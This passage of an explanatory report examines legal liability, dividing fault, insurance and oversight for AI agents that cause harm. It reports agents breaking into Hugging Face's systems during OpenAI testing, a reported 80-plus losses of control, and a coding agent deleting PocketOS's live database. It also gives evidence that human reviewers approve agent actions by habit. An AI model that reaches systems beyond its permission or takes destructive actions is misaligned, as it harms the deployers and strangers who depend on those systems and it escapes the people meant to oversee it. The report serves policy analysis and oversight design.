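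In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure and no customer was directing them, so under this reasoning OpenAI could not easily say that some other user had accessed Hugging Face. But if agents are tools, their own intentions don't count, and Hugging Face would need to show that a person intended the access. That could be difficult, because OpenAI's staff believed the test they were running was isolated.

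In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He had not meant it to do so much damage. The courts upheld his conviction because he had intended the program to enter computers without permission, and the law at the time did not require him to intend the damage. Unlike in Morris's case, nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended a break-in.

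The CFAA would be even less useful to PocketOS. If an agent's access counts as its user's, then PocketOS accessed its own database with a token it had created.

### Closing the gap in American law

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The law firm Baker Botts dates the change to 1 January 2026 and describes the ban as narrow but targeted.

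The law creates no new ground of liability, so a claimant still has to prove an existing one, such as negligence or a defect. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were also at fault. If an agent deletes a stranger's files, for example, its developer can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen such an action. These two arguments are similar in practice, so the law's effect will depend heavily on how strictly judges separate them. Even so, the law rightly makes the defendant address what people could have known.

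Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would go further with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on 1 October 2026, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but did not implement reasonable safeguards. The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general go to court to stop developers and operators from committing hacking offences.

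The bill addresses the problem of intent in the Hugging Face case because a prosecutor would not need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. OpenAI clearly knew its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability, so the dispute would be about its safeguards. But prosecutors could not use the bill to punish anyone for the July attack, because the American constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

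The standard for operators is less clear. MeriTalk describes liability for those who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage, which treats the agent as the reckless party. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and judges who regard agents as tools would struggle to apply that definition to an agent. In an opinion article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley instead wrote of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". That wording is easier to apply because a court can ask what the user knew about the agent and which permissions she gave it.

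The bill also faces political obstacles, since President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. Hawley presents the bill as an application of ordinary product law, under which those who make a faulty product "have to pay for it" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). That is broadly true of physical injuries, but he overstates how well existing law covers financial losses. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat released a draft on 7 October that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

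### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims.

The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents access other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second claim is for public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

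Bonta relies on foreseeability, and neither claim requires the state to show that OpenAI intended the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The complaint also claims that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court accepts that number, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the later incidents were unforeseeable, though not every loss of control was an attack on outsiders.

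OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In a negligence case, *The T.J. Hooper* would count against this reply, because it held that an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care. If anything, an industry-wide warning makes the danger easier to foresee.

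California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, each defendant would owe $200,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. The state is also asking for court orders that would make OpenAI surrender profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests its models, which could cost the company far more. The public nuisance claim is probably more uncertain, because California has to show that risky tests inside a company affected the public, and most of the feared harm has not happened. No court has ruled on either claim yet.

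### Vicarious liability for deployers

Reformers have proposed several ways to assign liability without having to find a careless engineer. One is to treat an agent like an employee, as the legal scholar Anat Lior argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). If an agent did something that would have been wrongful for a human worker, its deployer would have to compensate the victim.

The best argument for this is that the present rules give companies a bad reason to automate, because doing so can reduce their liability. If a company's clerk carelessly deletes a customer's records, the company must pay for the harm. If an agent doing the clerk's job makes the same mistake, the customer may have to prove that the company itself was careless. The work and the harm are the same, so it is hard to see why the customer should be worse off.

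However, the rule needs a standard of conduct for agents. Deleting a million files in a minute would be reckless for a human clerk, but an agent may routinely do useful work at that speed. Judges could compare the agent with other agents, as in the test for misfunction, but then a deployer would escape liability whenever all agents were equally bad. The rule also makes the deployer pay first, even if it is a small firm that cannot inspect or change the model. And it doesn't help a deployer that is itself a victim, such as PocketOS, which would owe its customers compensation and gain no new claim of its own.

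### Liability modelled on animals

A proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would treat whoever runs an AI agent and decides where it may go like the keeper of an animal. Animals also act by themselves without being legal persons, and the law has long dealt with who is liable when they hurt someone. Under traditional American rules, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for harm that results from its dangerous nature, while the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was unusually dangerous.

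This approach sensibly ties liability to what the deployer knew. She would have some protection the first time an ordinary agent did something bizarre, but not if it had done so before. The approach also gives her a reason to limit the agent's permissions, which restrain it roughly as a fence restrains an animal.

The comparison with dogs is weaker here because many deployers can use copies of the same model. When one deployer's agent deletes a database, the others learn that their own agents might do the same, whereas a dog owner learns nothing about her own dog when someone else's bites a postman. Courts would have to decide whether one widely reported failure puts every deployer of the model on notice. If it does, nearly all of them become strictly liable, and the distinction between tame and dangerous agents disappears. A developer can also change an agent's behaviour overnight with an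 update, while a breeder has no such control over a dog after selling it.

German law makes people strictly liable for harm caused by their pets, but someone who keeps a domestic animal for her trade, such as a farmer with a sheepdog, can escape liability by proving that she took proper care. Most AI agents that cause serious damage are working for a business, so if the law copied this exception for them, most victims' claims would again depend on whether the deployer was careless. The deployer would at least have to prove that it took care.

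### Legal personality for agents

The most radical proposal is to make the agent itself liable. Companies are legal persons even though they have no bodies, so a legislature could in principle give software the same status. An agent might then own money, carry insurance and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, but by 2020 the Parliament had changed its mind. The US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

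Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), argue that legal personhood for AI agents would let people escape their own liability. A developer could leave a risky agent with almost no assets, so a victim who won a judgment against it would have nothing to collect. A legislature could require each agent to hold a minimum sum or insurance, but it could impose the same requirement on the deployer without creating a new kind of legal person.

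It is also unclear what would count as the legal person. One model may run as thousands of copies that each exist for a few minutes. If each copy were a person, most defendants would be gone before anyone filed a claim. If the model were the person, claims arising from every business's use of it would be against the same defendant, and one large judgment could use up the money meant for the other claims. The threat of paying damages also makes companies more careful because their owners and managers want to keep the money, but nobody has shown that it would have the same effect on a current agent.

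Vicarious liability is the most promising of the three for strangers whom an agent harms, because they can identify the defendant, who can still pursue the developer or tool provider. It would work better with a rule that the deployer's contracts cannot take away the victim's claim. The European directive already has such a rule for defective products.

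## Dividing the responsibility and the bill

PocketOS, Anysphere, Anthropic and Railway all contributed to the PocketOS deletion, so a claim against one of them raises the question of how much of the loss the others should bear. Computer scientists have developed ways to quantify a cause's contribution. Courts divide fault instead, and a contract or insurance policy often determines who pays before a court considers the case.

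### Where the but-for test fails

The usual test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this *but-for causation*. An investigator applies the same test when she replays a failure and changes one thing at a time.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, show the weakness of the but-for test with an 11-voter election. If Mr B beats Mr G by 6 votes to 5, each of Mr B's voters is a but-for cause of his victory, because he would have lost if any one of them had switched. If he wins 11–0, none of his voters is a but-for cause, because no single vote made a difference. Harm with redundant causes raises the same problem, because each party can truthfully say that the harm would have happened without it.

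Their solution builds on a definition of causality by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which tests a factor under changed circumstances. A vote in the 11–0 election counts as a cause because it would have been decisive if five other voters had chosen Mr G. The **degree of responsibility** of a cause is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that cause decisive. In the 11–0 election *k* is 5, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the 6–5 election *k* is 0, so each member of the majority has a degree of 1. The five people who voted for Mr G have a degree of 0, because they did not cause Mr B's victory.

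The degree of responsibility depends on how someone describes the situation. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. If the description includes only who threw, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, Billy's falls to 0. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may be no single right description, and considers it an advantage that people then have to argue about which one fits the world better. After an accident, however, the people arguing may have money at stake in which description is chosen.

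### Four conditions at PocketOS

As Crane first reported it, the loss required four conditions at once: the agent attempted the deletion, the token allowed it, Railway's API required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. Halpern describes a similar case, in which wet wood catches fire only if lightning strikes and somebody also drops a match. If each condition has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, then:

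loss = min(attempt, broad token, no confirmation, backups on the same volume)

Changing any one of the four conditions to 0 prevents the loss, so *k* is 0 and each condition has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 4, so they cannot be shares of a bill.

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a total into shares that do add up to it. A condition's **Shapley value** here is its share of the loss, which equals the probability that it completes the loss when the conditions arrive one at a time in a random order. All four conditions are necessary, so the last to arrive always completes the loss. Each comes last in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so each has a value of 1/4.

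The table compares the two measures. Its last two rows add a hypothetical second file containing an equally powerful token.

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter, 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Each member of the majority, 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Each condition at PocketOS | 1 | 1/4 |
| Each token, if there were two | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| Each other condition, if there were two tokens | 1 | 3/10 |

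The degree of responsibility helps engineers choose repairs. A degree of 1 means that removing that condition alone would have prevented the loss. When two tokens each have a degree of 1/2, an engineer has to deal with both.

The degree of responsibility can also show how fragile a system is before anything goes wrong. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) recommends it as a measure of resilience, which is greater when no single part has full responsibility for a task. On the day before the PocketOS deletion, three of the four conditions for the loss were already present. The data was safe only as long as the agent didn't attempt a deletion, so the agent's restraint had a degree of 1. If the system had also had a narrower token, a confirmation step and separate backups, each of the four safeguards would have had a degree of 1/4,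 and any three could have failed without a loss. The paper acknowledges that such redundancy makes a system somewhat less efficient.

The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a cost that people have agreed to share without arguing about fault, but they still have to agree on whether to count conditions or sides. Suppose the recovery costs $100,000. Railway is responsible for two conditions, the missing confirmation and the location of the backups. PocketOS is responsible for the token, and Anysphere and Anthropic are together responsible for the attempt. If they divide the cost among the four conditions, each condition's share is $25,000 and Railway owes $50,000. If they divide it among the three sides, Railway owes about $33,333, because each side could have prevented the loss alone.

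Railway recovered the data, so the outcome to explain is Saturday's disruption rather than a permanent loss. The fourth condition then becomes PocketOS's lack of a recent copy that it could restore by itself, for which PocketOS and Railway share responsibility.

### Why neither number measures blame

Both numbers are calculated the same way for people and things. The failed login was probably also necessary for the loss, so adding it to the model would give it a degree of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/5, the same as each condition that a company controlled.

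Chockler and Halpern define a separate **degree of blame**, the degree of responsibility a person could have expected her action to have, given what she believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, but nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

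A court may care more about what someone should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effect. If he had never heard of the side effect, his degree of blame is 0 based on what he knew, but high based on what he could have found in the medical literature. Similarly, Crane believed that the token could only change domains, so based on his actual beliefs he had almost no blame for storing it. Someone who thinks he should have checked the token's permissions would assign him more blame.

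Even this number is a poor measure of moral blame. Suppose an engineer knowingly takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying a customer's data to save himself a minute's work. If the data are lost, his degree of blame is at most 0.001, because the formula multiplies by that probability. Most people would blame him much more. Chockler and Halpern point out that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which both seem necessary for moral judgements.

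### Hilbert's five layers

To divide responsibility, people first have to match each condition to whoever controlled it. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposed a way to do this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes his five layers of human choice. The last column applies them to PocketOS.

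| Layer | What people choose | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | Anthropic chose what to reward, which may have encouraged the attempt |
| Training and alignment | Data, architecture and feedback | Anthropic again, for the same condition |
| Deployment | Audience, application, permissions and safeguards | Anysphere chose when Cursor stops for approval; PocketOS left the token within reach |
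| Instructions | What to ask for, including attempts to manipulate the system | The user set a staging task, and nobody asked for a deletion |
| Ongoing care | How to monitor failures and respond to them | Anysphere had to respond to earlier failures of Cursor's safeguards |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm when a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, and how responsibility should be divided. He does not claim that the answers produce exact percentages.

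The layers make it harder for a company to blame "the AI", because every row describes something that people decided. But the layers follow the life of an AI system, so two of the four conditions at PocketOS, which involve Railway's API and backups, have no obvious place in the table. An investigator should add a layer for the services the agent acts on.

Hilbert also suggests that when foreseeable harm occurs, companies could have to show that they took adequate care. This would help in a case like PocketOS, where outsiders know little about how Anysphere and Anthropic tested their products.

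### How a jury divided the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The case raises the same question about dividing fault between a system's maker and its user that arises when an AI agent causes harm, although Autopilot is not an AI agent in the sense used here.

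In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal accident involving Autopilot. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that this was the first federal jury verdict on such an accident.

The claimants criticised the design for letting drivers use Autopilot on that road, monitoring their attention only through their hands on the wheel, and limiting emergency braking to objects in the car's lane. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that no car at the time could have prevented the crash, and that McGee was the sole cause because he had kept his foot on the accelerator. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention.

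The driver's inattention was therefore a but-for cause. If Tesla's design or warnings were also necessary, each cause has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. The jury's division of 33% to 67% matches neither measure, presumably because the jurors were comparing how badly each side had behaved.

CarComplaints' article *Benavides v. Tesla* gives the exact award as $242,570,000, of which $200 million is punitive damages. The other $42.57 million is compensation, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. This compensation is Tesla's 33% share of the losses, so the jury must have valued them at $129 million in full.

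The other 67% came to about $86 million. McGee had already settled with the claimants, and unless he paid that much, they bear the difference. Some laws put this risk on the defendants instead. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the whole sum from any responsible party, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. Hilbert draws a comparison with Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, which can make one company pay the entire bill if nobody can divide the harm. The choice between these rules could matter more to an agent's victim than the percentages, because a small deployer may be unable to pay its share.

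The 33% may also affect the punitive damages. Tesla argues that Florida law limits them to three times the compensation after the reduction for shared fault, or about $128 million. It also argues that the US Constitution limits them to the amount of that reduced compensation, and that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case.

Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, and Tesla appealed. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports the claimants' response that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. The appeal was still open on 9 November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's latest argument that the driver's recklessness caused the crash.

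Unlike Benavides and Angulo, who were bystanders, PocketOS would be a claimant partly at fault. If a court allowed the claim, valued the loss at $200,000 and attributed 30% of the fault to PocketOS, PocketOS could recover at most $140,000. In many American states, it would recover nothing if its share of the fault were more than half.

### What contracts can and cannot shift

Companies that have a contract with each other may never reach this kind of division. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

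A term like this can work as a *disclaimer*, which stops the customer from recovering its own losses from the provider. Courts in many places refuse to enforce disclaimers in some circumstances, such as gross negligence. A contract may also contain an *indemnity*, which makes the customer repay the provider for claims that other people win against it. The words "solely responsible" may not be enough to create an indemnity, so a customer needs to check the rest of the contract for one.

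Neither kind of term binds someone who isn't a party to the contract. Suppose a clinic's agent sends a patient the wrong dose of a drug, and she is badly hurt. She never accepted the provider's terms, so they don't stop her from suing the provider. If she wins $1 million from the provider and the clinic has agreed to an indemnity, the provider can demand the money from the clinic. If the clinic has only $100,000, the provider pays the other $900,000.

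Making the customer responsible for everything is convenient for the provider, but it gives the provider less reason to fix the model, and the customer can't fix it. It would make more sense for the customer to pay for harm that follows from the permissions it chose, and for the provider to pay for harm from behavior that its own documentation rules out. A large customer may be able to negotiate these terms, but a company the size of PocketOS probably can't.

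If nobody sues, the loss stays with whoever suffered it first. Before the recovery, Crane expected to spend weeks reconciling his customers' accounts with the billing system.

### Insurance for agents

A deployer like PocketOS needs *first-party* cover for damage to its own data and operations, and *liability* cover for claims by its customers or other people. It may already have some of both without knowing it. Trout and colleagues write that most of the risk from agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning existing cyber and liability policies that insurers priced without agents in mind. They report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believe their customers manage AI risk adequately. Only one in five surveyed businesses claims to have a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

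Silent cover is a poor basis for planning because the insurer may dispute a claim. Some insurers are now adding AI exclusions, which makes the position clearer but leaves the deployer unprotected. Others have started to offer explicit cover, though Trout and colleagues describe it as early and inconsistent.

Agents are hard to insure because many depend on the same few models. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those caused by failures at model providers. Under that exclusion, PocketOS's coverage could depend on what the investigation found to be the cause. The insurer could blame the model's decision to delete the volume, while PocketOS could blame the token and the API. Deployers should ask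 in advance how their policies treat a loss with several causes.

Pricing is also difficult because agents change too fast for insurers to rely on past claims. Trout and colleagues suggest basing prices on performance tests and the customer's safeguards instead, so a deployer that uses access tokens with narrow permissions and keeps separate backups might pay less. They think explicit cover for billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers work together. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and several of his co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so they would benefit from the market they recommend.

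### Proposals for compulsory insurance

A victim gains little from a good claim against a deployer that has no money or insurance. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, as drivers do. The proposal would have limited compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some other serious harm. The European Commission's 2022 proposal on AI liability did not include the insurance requirement.

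Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is a useful model. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to wait while companies argue about software. Under a similar rule for agents, somebody would still have to divide the responsibility, but the insurer would bear the delay and the cost of the investigation.

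If insurers refuse to cover an agent, or charge more than it is worth to its deployer, compulsory insurance in effect bans the agent. Small companies would probably be affected first. Insurers also cannot cover every possible loss. For catastrophes, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for the developers of the most advanced models, along with government backstops. A legislature could begin by requiring insurance for agents that can physically injure strangers, where the harm is most serious and the victims had no chance to protect themselves by contract.

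## Deciding whether the failure justifies less autonomy

Even after the deployer has paid for the harm, the same agent could cause it again. The deployer therefore has to decide whether the agent should keep acting as freely as before or whether, for example, a person should approve its riskier actions. People give four reasons for restricting an agent after a failure.

- **Evidence.** The failure shows that the agent is less reliable than its deployer thought.
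- **Ignorance.** Nobody knows the cause yet, so the agent could fail again at any time.
- **Answerability.** Somebody should be able to answer for what the agent does next.
- **Sanction.** The agent did something wrong and should suffer a penalty for it.

How long a restriction should last depends partly on the deployer's reason for it. If she restricts the agent only because she doesn't know what caused the failure, she should reconsider when she finds the cause, whereas a sanction could continue after someone has repaired the fault.

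### How much one failure shows

To learn anything from a failure, a deployer needs a starting assumption about how often the agent fails. The simplest is a *uniform prior*, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the first task. Her estimate then follows from a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession:

estimated failure rate = (failures + 1) / (tasks + 2)

After 150 clean tasks, the estimated failure rate is 1/152, or 0.66%. If the agent fails on the next task, the estimate rises to 2/153, or 1.31%. The table compares this agent with one that failed after 10,000 clean tasks, and gives the probability that the agent's true failure rate is above 1%.

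| Clean tasks before the failure | Estimate before | Estimate after | Chance of a true rate above 1%, before | Chance of a true rate above 1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.66% | 1.31% | 22% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The failure doubles both estimates because it raises the numerator from 1 to 2. But if the deployer will not tolerate a failure rate above 1%, only the estimate for the agent with the short record is now over her limit. Even for that agent, the chance that the true rate is above 1% is only slightly more than 50%.

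The result for the newer agent also depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the deployer knows that similar agents fail about once in 10,000 tasks, and gives that knowledge as much weight as 10,000 tasks done by her own agent. Her estimate after the failure is then about 0.02%, well below the limit. Giving it that much weight is reasonable only if those agents were doing similar work.

### Adding the stakes

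A fixed limit ignores what a failure costs. Suppose a person could review each of the experienced agent's tasks for $5 and would catch 90% of failures. At a failure rate of 0.02%, the average saving from a review is 0.0002 × 0.9 × the cost of a failure. If a failure costs $500,000, a review saves $90 on average and is worth the $5. If a failure costs $10,000, a review saves $1.80 on average, which is less than it costs.

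The failure changes neither decision. At the earlier estimate of 0.01%, a review would have saved $45 in the expensive case and $0.90 in the cheap one, so the deployer should already have been reviewing the expensive tasks. One failure after 10,000 clean tasks changes the decision only if a failure costs between roughly $28,000 and $56,000. Deployers who restrict an agent after a failure are often correcting an earlier mistake.

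### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that every task is an independent test of the same thing. Agents break this assumption in two ways.

An agent's tasks change over time. Suppose that only 20 of the 10,000 clean tasks involved a failed login with a powerful token nearby, and that the agent deleted a database the next time this happened. The formula gives 2/23, or 8.7%, for those situations alone, which is more than 400 times the overall estimate. If the deployer is about to give the agent more work of that kind, 8.7% is the better estimate, though 21 cases are not many and a replay can supply more. An update to the model also makes the old record less relevant, because the earlier tasks tested a different version.

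Copies of an agent also tend to fail together. If 1,000 copies of one model complete ten tasks each, that counts as 10,000 tests in the formula. But if the copies share a fault that appears only when a login fails, and no login failed during those tasks, the tests provide no evidence about the fault. When a popular service later changes its login system, hundreds of copies could fail on the same day. Those failures would be closer to one piece of evidence about the model than to hundreds, but they would still cause hundreds of losses. One copy's failure is therefore a reason to consider restricting all of them.

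The public accounts of the PocketOS deletion do not include the number of tasks the agent had completed beforehand, so an outsider cannot apply even the simple formula.

### Restricting the agent until the cause is known

During an investigation, the deployer often can't tell a rare accident from a fault that any failed login will trigger. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a fault, which would cost her another $100,000 within the week. Her expected loss is then $10,000. Requiring approvals that week would cost $2,000, so they are worthwhile if they prevent more than a fifth of that loss.

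Not knowing the cause is a strong reason for a short restriction but a weak reason for a long one. Each further week costs another $2,000 and is less likely to teach the investigators anything new. They may never find a definite cause in a trained model. If ignorance justified indefinite restrictions, it would justify them for almost every agent, since nobody fully understands why any of these models behaves as it does. The deployer should therefore set a date for deciding whether to keep the restriction, and base that decision on the failure rate and the stakes. She could make an exception if the developer is withholding the logs, because otherwise the developer could get the restriction lifted by waiting.

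### Making a person answerable

A person who must approve each risky action can answer for it only if she understands it and has a real chance to refuse. Otherwise she is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent has more autonomy in practice than its deployer's policy states if approvals are a formality. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen shows them the likely consequences. A deployer can also insert test proposals that contain serious mistakes to see whether reviewers notice, and block the proposed actions even if reviewers approve them.

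A deployer can make somebody answerable for an agent without reducing the agent's autonomy. A manager who chose the agent's tools, reads its logs and can withdraw it can explain a failure better than an employee who clicked "approve" on an unreadable command. So answerability is always a reason to put somebody in charge, but it is a reason to require approvals only when the approver can judge what she is approving.

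### Reviewers who approve by habit

Considerable evidence suggests that people approve agents' actions without much scrutiny. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, and partway through each tester's session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

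Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was defending its decision to make the automated check the default, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects. The decline is probably more informative than the overall refusal rate, because low stakes would have affected early prompts too.

If real reviewers do this badly, the earlier calculations change. When a failure costs $500,000, a $5 review that catches 13.6% of failures saves $13.60 instead of $90. A review that catches 5% saves $5, which only covers its cost. The temporary approvals during the investigation would no longer be worth their cost at either rate, because they had to prevent a fifth of the expected loss to break even.

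Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over a similar period in the same projects, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they cannot rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify more approvals.

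Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effects clear. For example, a request to run a script may look routine whatever the script contains.

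Setting rules in advance for what an agent may do does not necessarily prevent overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action individually, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for things like spending money and deleting files. The people with standing rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they often said yes.

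However, people don't approve everything by habit: Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study, which found that experienced users let the agent run longer but interrupt it more often. So the evidence counts against asking users to approve every command, but not against restricting agents in general. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

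A long run of approvals is poor evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

### When people would do worse

A deployer who takes a task away from an agent usually has to give it to a person, who will also make mistakes. Suppose the agent fails in 0.02% of tasks and an employee would fail in 0.05%. Moving 10,000 tasks to employees raises the expected number of failures from two to five.

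People may not make this comparison fairly after an accident. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that people quickly withdraw trust in automation after an unexpected error. An employer who stops trusting an agent for this reason might forgive an employee for the same mistake.

Adding human approval may not make an agent safer either. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because a model graded the sessions and users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

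The comparison also depends on how much harm each failure can do. An employee deleting files by hand may notice a mistake after the third file, while an agent may finish all 48,000. A hundred employees are also unlikely to make the same mistake on the same morning, whereas a hundred copies of an agent might. Tomašev and colleagues add that for critical tasks, close monitoring could make an agent more expensive than a person.

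### Near misses and moral luck

Suppose agents at two companies each delete a live database because a login failed. The first company's cloud provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours, but the second's does not. The second company will probably restrict its agent more severely, although both agents did the same thing for the same reason.

Philosophers call the underlying problem *moral luck*, a term that Bernard Williams introduced and that he and Thomas Nagel developed in the 1970s. In a standard example, two drivers carelessly run a red light, and one hits a child who happens to be crossing. Most people blame that driver more, even though neither driver controlled whether a child was there. Similarly, *Moral luck in investment contexts* (Max and Uhl, 2023) found that people judged identical investment decisions to be less moral when the investments lost money.

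Susan Wolf proposes a compromise in which outsiders blame both drivers equally, but the driver who killed the child accepts a special connection to the death. This compromise works well for agents. The company that lost its data owes more to its customers, but it has no better reason than the other company to expect another deletion. A harmless near miss therefore deserves the same response as a disaster with the same cause, and in Laplace's formula each counts as one failure.

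There are two qualifications. First, a disaster may show that the stakes were higher than anyone had assumed, although a company can usually work out what it might have lost in a near miss. Second, if a deliberate safeguard prevented the harm, the deployer can reasonably rely on it next time and restrict the agent less. She can't if the harm was avoided by luck, for example because somebody happened to have copied the data that morning.

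### When the permissions were at fault

A deployer may object that restricting an agent is pointless if the real mistake was giving it too much access. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) made its API safer, which protects customers regardless of how their agents behave.

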